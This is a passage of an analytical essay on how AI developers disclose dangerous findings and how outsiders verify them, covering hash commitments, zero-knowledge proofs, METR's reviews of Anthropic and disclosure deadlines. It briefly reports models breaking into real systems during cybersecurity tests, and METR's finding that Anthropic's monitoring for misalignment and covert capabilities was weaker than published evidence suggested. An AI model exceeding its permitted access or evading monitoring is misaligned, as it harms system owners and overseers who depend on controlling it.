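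Newer figures measure how people feel about AI, which is different from whether they trust what AI companies say. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October 2026 index, based on a survey of more than 7,300 US adults, that put their feelings about AI at 42 out of 100, slightly more negative than positive. Someone who believes everything the companies say about AI might dislike it more for that reason.

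Low trust is harmful when a warning is correct, especially if the developer can't safely publish its evidence. Suppose a developer tells banks to replace an encryption method within a year, without explaining why. A bank that trusts the developer will start work, while one that suspects a publicity stunt will wait for evidence that may never be safe to publish. The high figure for independent experts suggests that people might be more willing to listen if someone outside the company had checked the claim.

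### What staff expect and what the public expects

People at AI companies expect far more from the technology than other people do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares surveys of US adults and Anthropic staff, both conducted in August 2026.

| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% of adults | 91% |
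| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of adults who use AI at work | 59% |

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives more detail about the method. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the US population. Anthropic got answers from 1,334 of its employees. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out of the percentages. The 39% is therefore between 31% and 34% of everyone who was asked.

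Staff access to secret models may explain part of the gap between their views and the public's, but the survey can't establish this. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. Once there, they use AI all day, often for programming, which it does well. Many also own shares that would gain value if they were right. Any of these could produce a gap even if the company published everything it knew.

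Most people know AI through ordinary products. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the technology as "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails has little reason to expect Nobel-level work from it, whether or not its developer is withholding anything.

Employees and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, which also counts against secrecy as the main cause. If employees had been thinking of hidden abilities in existing models, they should have rated present-day AI much more highly than the public did. But they may have been thinking only of released products, or being discreet in a survey run by their employer.

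Morning Consult put the same questions to another 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September. The share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof about a week before, and had released Astra shortly before that. Publicity about new models may have changed some minds, but plenty of other AI news came out in those weeks. Even if the announcements caused the whole increase, they closed only about a tenth of the original 52-point gap.

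Anthropic surveyed every department, so it could compare employees who work with unreleased models with those who don't. But researchers and salespeople differ in other ways too, so a randomised experiment would be better. Experimenters could show some members of the public, chosen at random, what an unreleased model had done, show the others only what released models can do, and ask both groups the same question.

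Whatever caused the gap, secrecy makes it harder to settle who is right. If the staff are right, most people are unprepared for the next four years. If they are wrong, outsiders can't easily correct them, because the staff can always say they have seen something the critics have not.

### When a disclosure costs trust

More disclosure does not always produce more trust. A frightening but incomplete warning can leave people anxious and unsure what to do, as the confusion after 2 December showed. *Deliberation, context, emotion and trust*, a study based on interviews with adults in Germany about COVID-19 vaccination, concluded that people need transparent information to trust the process but react sensitively to unsettling messages about side effects. A developer that has only the alarming part of an answer may do better to wait a day and publish it together with information people can act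 on.

Repeated warnings can also lose credibility. The harm that many people feared from GPT-2 and Mythos Preview did not happen, and someone who remembers both episodes might reasonably pay less attention to the next warning. This is unfair to a developer whose warning worked, because when defenders act in time to prevent the harm, the warning looks exaggerated. The developer can partly protect itself by saying beforehand what it expects to happen if nobody acts, and by later reporting what defenders found and fixed.

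People also easily suspect that warnings are advertisements when so much money is at stake. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity, is now worth more than $1 trillion on the stock market, and is losing allies who helped to make it. Even if every warning from such a company is sincere, people who suspect a sales pitch will discount the true ones.

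Developers add to the problem by sharing good news faster than bad. They have announced mathematical breakthroughs within days or weeks, while the public has learned of employees' doubts about controlling the same kinds of model mostly through anonymous sources. Readers who notice this pattern have reason to treat voluntary announcements as publicity. They have less reason to dismiss a disclosure that makes the developer look bad. When Anthropic told investors that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, it was unlikely to be promoting its shares, although securities law had given it a strong reason to disclose the break-ins.

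## How can outsiders check a claim whose evidence stays secret?

A developer that can't safely publish its evidence can still support its claim in three ways. It can publish a code computed from the secret text, so that when the text is safe to release, outsiders can check that the wording hasn't changed. It can prove one mathematical fact about the secret. Or it can show all the evidence to a reviewer whom the public has reason to believe. AI companies and people close to them tried all three in 2026, with mixed results.

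### Committing to a text without showing it

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one comma produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its code, or to find two texts with the same code.

A company can use such a function to commit to a statement it isn't ready to publish. Suppose its researchers find a flaw in a cipher on 3 March. They write down what they found, add a long string of random characters, and put both through the hash function. They post the resulting code, called a hash commitment, where enough people will see it that nobody can later dispute the date. A year later, when defenders have replaced the cipher, the researchers publish the text and the random string. Anyone can then hash them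 again and compare the result with the code from March.

A match proves that the text existed by 3 March and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the text is true, because a company can hash a false statement as easily as a true one. A company could also cheat by posting one hash of "the cipher is broken" and another of "the cipher is sound", then revealing the text of whichever turned out to be right. Readers can rule this out only if the company says in advance how many hashes it will post and eventually reveals the text behind all of them, and until then they know only that the company has written something down.

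The random string is easy to forget, and leaving it out can ruin the commitment. Shortly before Anthropic published its lattice papers in November, it briefed Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Cardano. He posted a hash of the main paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. According to Aaronson, Michael DeBono then recovered the title with the help of two AI models, Gemini and Fable, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be". DeBono could check each guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the posted hash, without having to break the hash function.

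The title was 16 words long, so an exact guess sounds hopeless. But cryptographers build their titles from a fairly small stock of technical phrases, and AI models know that stock well. Suppose someone combines such phrases into a billion plausible titles. A computer that tries ten million hashes a second gets through the list in

$$\frac{10^9}{10^7} = 100 \text{ seconds}.$$

If Hoskinson had added a random 256-bit string, each title would have had $2^{256}$ possible versions, or about $10^{77}$. At the same speed, the computer would need more than $10^{62}$ years to test every version of a single title. Adding the string would have had no drawback for Hoskinson, since he could have published it along with the title.

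His mistake did little damage because Anthropic released the papers that evening. The same mistake would be much more serious with a shorter secret. If someone who knew about the December findings had posted a plain hash of the weakened algorithm's name, a reader with a list of common algorithms could have identified the algorithm in less than a second.

Anthropic had made better use of hashes in April, when it announced Mythos Preview. It published hashes relating to flaws that software makers had not yet fixed, so that it could later prove what it had already found. Hashes suit software flaws because the finder can reveal the details once the flaw is fixed. Until then, readers couldn't tell whether the hidden flaws were serious. They also couldn't use the hashes to confirm Anthropic's claim that there were thousands, unless it posted a hash for every flaw.

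Hashes could have settled one question that the encryption statement of 5 December left open, but only if the companies had planned ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, but they withheld the dates. To prove that a discovery dated from October, for example, a company would have had to post a hash in October, and an unexplained hash from an AI laboratory would probably have started rumours.

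A developer could post a hash of its research records every week, whether or not it had found anything, so that outsiders would learn nothing from the timing of the posts. If it hashed each entry separately, adding a different random string to each, and then hashed the list of hashes, it could later reveal one entry without showing the others. This would let it prove when it wrote down a finding, and perhaps when it told the government.

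### Proving a fact about a secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser helped invent the idea in the 1980s. In December, the two companies cited her argument for continuing cryptographic research.

A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. You want to convince a red-green colour-blind friend that the balls are different colours. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and shows them to you again. You say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is $1/2^{20}$, or less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers your friend should be convinced, but still won't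 know which ball is red.

Computer scientists can now do something similar for an entire program, without the repeated questions. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), an article by a computer security company, gives a small example. A program takes two private numbers, adds them and publishes the total. Someone who runs it on 2 and 3 gets a proof that the program ran and output 5. Anyone can check the proof, but it doesn't reveal whether the private numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. If the program tests a secret design instead of adding numbers, the owner can prove that the design passed without revealing the design.

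### Google's secret circuits

On 31 March 2026, Google announced that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with far fewer resources than earlier estimates had suggested (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). Its researchers had designed two quantum circuits, or sequences of operations for a quantum computer. They withheld both to avoid giving attackers a "roadmap", and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders verify a claim without seeing the secret evidence. They had also consulted the US government.

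Google had a particular reason to offer evidence, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence and an alarming estimate can do damage even if it is wrong. Babbush and Neven wrote that unsubstantiated estimates "can themselves represent an attack on the system". Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, called Google's approach reasonable in principle for a problem with "no good precedent".

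The proof covered less than the announcement did. In the figures, a logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory, which engineers would build from hundreds of physical qubits. A Toffoli gate is a resource-intensive operation, and the number of these gates largely determines how long a calculation takes.

| What Google claimed | Figures | Whether the proof covered it |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of adding two points on the curve | 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, or 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates | Yes |
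| The cost of a whole attack | Under 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or under 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates | No |
| The machine and the time an attacker would need | Fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and a few minutes | No |

An attack repeats the addition many times, and both totals for a whole attack are about 33 times the gate count for a single addition. Specialists can check that step from published work. The last row depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built. Physics World gives the running time as 18 minutes or possibly less, and Trail of Bits puts it at nine minutes at best. The difference matters for Bitcoin because its transactions take ten minutes on average, and a fast enough attacker could steal coins while a payment was still going through. But Google's current processor has 105 physical qubits, and the attacker's machine would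 need almost 5,000 times as many.

Even for the addition, Google proved that the circuits had passed a test, which is slightly weaker than proving them correct. The test program simulated every operation of a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs and stopped with an error if any answer was wrong. A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would pass the whole test only about once in 8,000 attempts, but one that failed on one input in 10,000 would pass about two times in five. The test is good enough here because an attack on elliptic curves can tolerate rare failures.

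Two days after the announcement, a member of a US standards agency mailing list asked about independent review. Ivezic (2026) replied in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* that the proof was arguably a stronger check on this type of claim than traditional peer review.

On 17 April, Trail of Bits published a forged proof. It appeared to show a circuit that beat both of Google's on every measure, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's original verification software accepted the proof. The real circuit behind the forgery used almost six million Toffoli gates, and no quantum computer could have run it.

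Trail of Bits had exploited two bugs in Google's test program. To save computing time, the program did not check that the operation codes in the secret file were valid. With certain invalid codes, it carried out a Toffoli gate but skipped the line that counted it. The program also allowed one qubit to be both the input and the output of the same operation, which erased the qubit's value. Quantum operations have to be reversible, so a real machine can't erase a value like that. Being able to erase values made the circuit much easier to design.

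Trail of Bits could have made the proof show any count, including a believable two million rather than a zero that would have made any specialist suspicious.

Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits found them only because Google had published the test program with thorough instructions. The firm argues that zero-knowledge proofs "redistribute" trust rather than eliminate it. Readers have to trust the people who wrote the test program, the compiler and the proof software instead of the scientists who made the claim. If a developer also keeps the test program secret, a zero-knowledge proof gives outsiders very little assurance.

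Machine-checked mathematics has a similar limitation, because a computer can confirm every step of a proof of the wrong statement. Matthew Green notes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that such proofs are very sensitive to the theorem's wording, and that an expert often has to judge whether the wording is right.

Google's secret did not last long. The published qubit counts gave outsiders a clue. Trail of Bits pointed out that a circuit based on one well-known method would need 512 extra qubits to keep its most resource-intensive step reversible, so Google must have found a way around that problem. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other people had matched the circuits and then improved on them by 2 June. Their work supported Google's estimate more convincingly than the proof had, and it also removed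 most of the protection gained by withholding the circuits.

### Could a proof have supported the December claims?

Zero-knowledge proofs would have been awkward for Anthropic and OpenAI in December, because the statement being proved has to be public. If a company proves that it can attack a particular algorithm, everyone learns which algorithm it is. The company could instead prove that it has an attack on at least one of five listed algorithms, which would hide the target better but still give rivals a shortlist.

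If an attack is practical on ordinary computers, a company can demonstrate it without an elaborate proof. An outsider could generate a fresh pair of keys, send the company the public one and wait for it to return the private one. Anthropic's attack on HAWK took a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and Green similarly says the company could hand over code and let people watch it recover keys. He thinks subtler results, such as the faster attack on seven-round AES, are much harder to check.

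The December weaknesses may be of the subtler kind. If an attack cuts the work from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{100}$, cryptographers will take it very seriously, but nobody can complete it. The company could only demonstrate it on a smaller version of the algorithm or ask experts to check the mathematics.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Reviewers can assess things that nobody knows how to test with a program, such as whether a company's argument for its own safety is sound. The most detailed public examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic.

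Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. METR read the internal version, which contains material that Anthropic removed for the public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or its alignment training.

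Developers would prefer a different reason, because this one gets weaker with every better model. Anthropic listed among the limitations of its argument that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed. METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

The withheld material changed their view of Anthropic's monitoring of its models in particular. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers still don't know what the examples were, but they have learned that the published evidence gave too favourable an impression of the monitoring, which Anthropic's report alone couldn't have shown them.

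This review was fairly light. METR worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing such a critical review to appear, but the veto is still a serious defect because the public would never see a review that a company had blocked.

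METR had much better access for its next study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

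METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on tasks with clearly specified goals about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Its main statistical estimate was 1.9 times, which fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

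This right matters a lot because, without such a notice, readers can't distinguish a report with nothing missing from one with its main evidence removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, included a similar notice that the redactions did not hide anything else important to the conclusions, except where METR said so. But a notice can't replace the evidence. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently, and outsiders can't check.

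### Careful wording, and a missed incident

METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

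METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "not yet by a factor of 2", which would also be true of 1.2 and would have led many readers to imagine a number well below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

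A company may also find things because it is preparing for a review. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no other case as serious.

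Anthropic missed the fourth incident, which dated from January, because it had relied on an automated search that was less thorough than staff realised. The company had not been hiding the incident, and METR did not have to discover it. Reviewers can therefore be useful even when a developer is honest.

Outside reviewers can also get a company to correct its own account. In May, METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report. The second accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

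### The cryptographers' group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which reviewed Anthropic's lattice results in November, is a much looser arrangement. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity and advise on disclosure and on notifying people affected by a weakness. Otto (2026) observed in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group had not said how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

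Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group, then had to explain that it was independent and that he was not hinting at anything. Both statements may well have been true, but the announcement was an unfortunate start for a group whose value depends on its distance from the AI companies.

CIRG's first assessment shows which claims an expert reviewer can test. Anthropic gave several members its mathematical results two weeks before publication. They studied the attack, tried to improve it and estimated the computing resources it would need, partly with the help of AI models. They couldn't check Anthropic's unsuccessful searches for other attacks in the same way. CIRG wrote only that Anthropic "said" it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers. A failed search is good evidence of safety if the models searched hard and competently,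 but the cryptographers had to take Anthropic's word for the result.

### Access, leaks and dismissals

Reviewers usually depend on the company they review. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat "No". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and had compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

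METR's published reviews partly answer the concern that reviewers are captive, since a captive reviewer would hardly have called Anthropic's main safety argument far from adequate. But METR also agreed that the current risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator concludes that a company's best model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees. An AI company could then end a voluntary review, an option that banks don't have with their supervisors.

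The people who see the evidence may also talk about it. Hoskinson posted his hash. Nadim Kobeissi said publicly that he had seen the unreleased paper and that the result appeared to have come entirely from prompting Claude, according to Raw Story. Neither man revealed the method, but both strengthened the rumours before Anthropic had announced anything.

Consulting more reviewers can make a developer's claim more credible, but it also raises the risk of a leak. If each reviewer has a 2% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five reviewers and 33% with twenty. A developer may accept that risk for a result it is about to publish, but much less readily for an attack that must stay secret for years.

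Reviewers also need employees to speak frankly to them, and firings at OpenAI may have made that harder. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which gives both sides, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

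The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to judge who is right. A company has good reason to restrict what its staff send to an evaluator, since the material could include trade secrets or details of an attack, but it could also use those restrictions to punish someone for an unwelcome warning. Whatever happened in this case, staff at any AI company who read about it have a reason to say less to evaluators. OpenAI and its competitors could reduce the damage by making written agreements with evaluators in advance about what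 employees may tell them and through which channels.

### Nothing more to declare

None of these methods can prove that a developer has no further dangerous secrets. A hash commitment covers only the text the company chose to hash. A company could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that every record in an archive passes some test, but not that the archive is complete. A reviewer has the advantage of being able to search for what is missing, but only where the company allows it and only during the visit.

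A clean review should still change people's minds to some extent. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a company is holding back a second serious finding, and that a reviewer would discover it 60% of the time. If the reviewer finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%.$$

If the reviewer saw only documents the company selected, the chance of discovery might be 5% rather than 60%, and the probability would fall only to about 49%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz similarly cautions that trusting the August report means assuming that Anthropic did not silently leave out something worse.

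The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers were in nearly this position. Their assessment, published on 30 November, was sound on lattices. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about unrelated weaknesses in other cryptography. If the October date in EconoTimes is right, Anthropic already knew of one of these weaknesses when it sent the cryptographers its lattice drafts. Anyone who had read the assessment as a complete list of what Anthropic knew about breaking encryption would have been badly wrong, through no fault of the reviewers.

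Reviewers can at least ask an executive to sign a statement that the company has given them everything relevant to their question. Leaving out evidence is often lawful, but if the company had done so, the signed statement would be a specific falsehood that a court or regulator might be able to punish. The signature would not prove that the statement was true.

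## Could disclosure follow a fixed schedule?

A developer that chooses when to disclose an unreleased capability can wait for a convenient moment, and outsiders will search the timing for clues. A schedule set in advance would remove that choice. Software security researchers have followed such schedules for about 25 years.

Someone who finds a software flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maintainers and sets a deadline, commonly 90 days. The maintainers write a patch, users install it, and the finder then publishes the details. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder publishes anyway. Many policies allow only about a week when attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then mainly stops victims from defending themselves.

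### Why finders set deadlines

In the 1990s, software companies often ignored private reports of security flaws for months, and some threatened to sue the people who sent them. Frustrated researchers began publishing flaws immediately, which hurried the companies but also helped attackers. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a compromise of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days when it started in 2014, and much of the industry followed. By mid-2019 the team reported that software makers had fixed about 96% of its findings before the deadline.

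The deadline also protects the finder from suspicion about its timing. If Google publishes a flaw in a competitor's product during the week of a big launch, it can show that it reported the flaw 90 days earlier.

In 2025 Project Zero began a trial that goes further. About a week after reporting a flaw to a product's maker, it publishes the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Because every flaw gets the same kind of notice, readers can't tell from it whether the team is worried.

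Anthropic reports flaws to other organisations too, and its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets much shorter deadlines for reports sent from 1 January 2027.

| Step | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Turning to an outside coordinator when a maintainer doesn't answer | 30 days | 15 days |
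| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are using | 7 days | 7 days |

The company argues that the 90-day norm made sense when a flaw could stay private for months. AI models can now help write fixes, and increasingly, if one model can find a flaw, another can too.

### A queue of unfixed flaws

The best public evidence on whether maintainers can keep up comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has shared its Mythos models with defenders since April 2026. Anthropic also does its own searches of open-source software and keeps a public record of some of what it finds.

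By 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them in the ledger. Patrick Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, excluded duplicates and findings Anthropic had withdrawn, which left 5,276. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Anthropic had not yet reported the remaining 193.

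On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 more fixes since 8 September. At that pace, clearing the 4,866 would take almost 50 years.

The true patch rate is probably higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's own dashboard and found 629 flaws for which maintainers had released a patch, about 12% of those reported. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Even at 12%, a 30-day deadline would expire before many flaws were fixed.

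Deadlines put pressure on companies that could fix a flaw but would rather not. Many open-source maintainers, however, are volunteers with more reports than they can handle. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and still had nine to assess. Publishing a flaw because an overworked volunteer missed a date exposes the software's users without making the volunteer any faster. Anthropic says it will include patches with its reports where possible and agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch, which should help more than the deadline.

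Under the new policy, whoever grades a flaw's severity also decides whether the maintainer gets 30 days or 45. VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so the choice of grader would change the deadline for many maintainers.

Another weakness of Anthropic's disclosure deadline is that it runs from when the company reports a flaw, not from when a model finds it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The rest can wait indefinitely without missing a deadline. Anthropic has also let some deadlines slip after reporting flaws. In November it was still holding reports on serious flaws that had passed the 90-day limit, and it gave those maintainers 30 more days. Zorz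 (2026) observed in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one.

### Findings that nobody can patch

The flaw in SHA-1, an older relative of the SHA-256 hash function, was in its mathematics. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a way to produce two texts with the same code in about $2^{69}$ steps, rather than the expected $2^{80}$. Nobody carried out such an attack until 2017, when researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, made two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 code. Google followed its standard rule of waiting 90 days before releasing the software. But in 2022 the US standards agency gave organisations until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1.

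The 90 days gave website operators and software makers a little time to block the easiest attacks. They made no difference to the full repair, which will have taken about 25 years from the first serious warning. No single vendor can patch every product that uses a cryptographic method, because standards bodies write the specification, thousands of companies build it into their products, and customers decide when to replace those products.

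Anthropic's policy makes an exception for flaws that require changing a specification or that affect hard-to-update software, such as software in critical infrastructure. In these cases the company will agree on a timeline with the vendor. That might work for a flaw in one manufacturer's power-station controller, but elliptic-curve cryptography has no single vendor to negotiate with.

Disclosure of a general capability is even harder to schedule. A software flaw is either in the code or not, so the obvious starting point is the day someone confirms it. But a model's hacking skill builds up gradually during training, and the date its developer discovers it depends on which tests staff run and when. The end point is just as unclear, because the developer can train its own model to refuse dangerous requests but can't remove the skill from a competitor's model or a stolen copy.

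People can repair the systems the model might attack, but that work has no natural completion date. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They called on AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* noted that the signatories set no deadlines and made no specific commitments.

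### Proposals for a capability clock

The fullest attempt to adapt the software model is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A dual-use capability is one that can serve harmful or beneficial purposes. Under the proposal, developers and others who find evidence of such a capability would report it to a coordinator, which would decide which reports matter and pass them to the agencies and companies that can respond. If a model turned out to be good at designing toxins, for example, the coordinator might alert health officials and the firms that make DNA to order.

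The schedule starts when there is evidence of a capability, so defenders may hear of it long before release. The coordinator decides who learns of it next. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to give defenders as much time as possible, and put much less weight on a date for telling the public. Their system could therefore work as designed without most people hearing about the capability.

They allowed for both voluntary and mandatory reporting. The closest thing to a mandatory channel at the time was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to share safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the encryption case, US agencies did much of a coordinator's work but followed no published timetable.

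In an October 2024 article in *Time*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed that a developer should tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined by the developer's own safety plan. Kokotajlo had recently left OpenAI, and Ball was a policy researcher who worried less about catastrophe. They also called for legal protection for whistleblowers, and for developers to publish the goals they train models to follow and their arguments that the models are safe.

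California's SB 53 later protected some whistleblowers and made large developers publish their safety frameworks, but it did not require the immediate public announcement. OpenAI, where Ball was working by then, came close to making one voluntarily when it warned about Astra in August 2026.

The developer writes the safety plan, so it also controls when the disclosure schedule starts. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how much discretion this gives a developer. METR thought the July models might already have passed the threshold, but in November Anthropic was still telling investors that it might pass it soon. If a public disclosure schedule had depended on that threshold, it would have started months earlier under METR's judgement than under Anthropic's.

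METR's 2025 suggestion that developers publish their disclosure rules would be a partial remedy. Developers would still decide, but outsiders could compare what they did with what they had promised. Important internal use is enough to trigger Charnock and colleagues' proposal, so it relies less on anyone judging a capability dangerous. A company usually knows when it has given staff a model, but it may argue for months about what the model can do.

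Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, proposes a fixed waiting period rather than a fixed schedule for announcements. Legislators would require a developer that had trained a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training ended before using it to help build the next one. Evaluators could examine the model during that time. The proposal is not yet law, and someone would still have to define "much stronger".

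### A number instead of an announcement

All of these schemes depend on someone noticing a particular event. Developers could instead publish the same measurement at regular intervals. OpenAI took a step in this direction on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist published figures on how well its models predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using perplexity, a measure of this ability, to compare developers and set shared safety standards.

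A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of text, across a huge collection of documents. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model text that it has not seen and record the probability $p_i$ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For $N$ tokens, the loss $L$ and the perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

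Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The perplexity is 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

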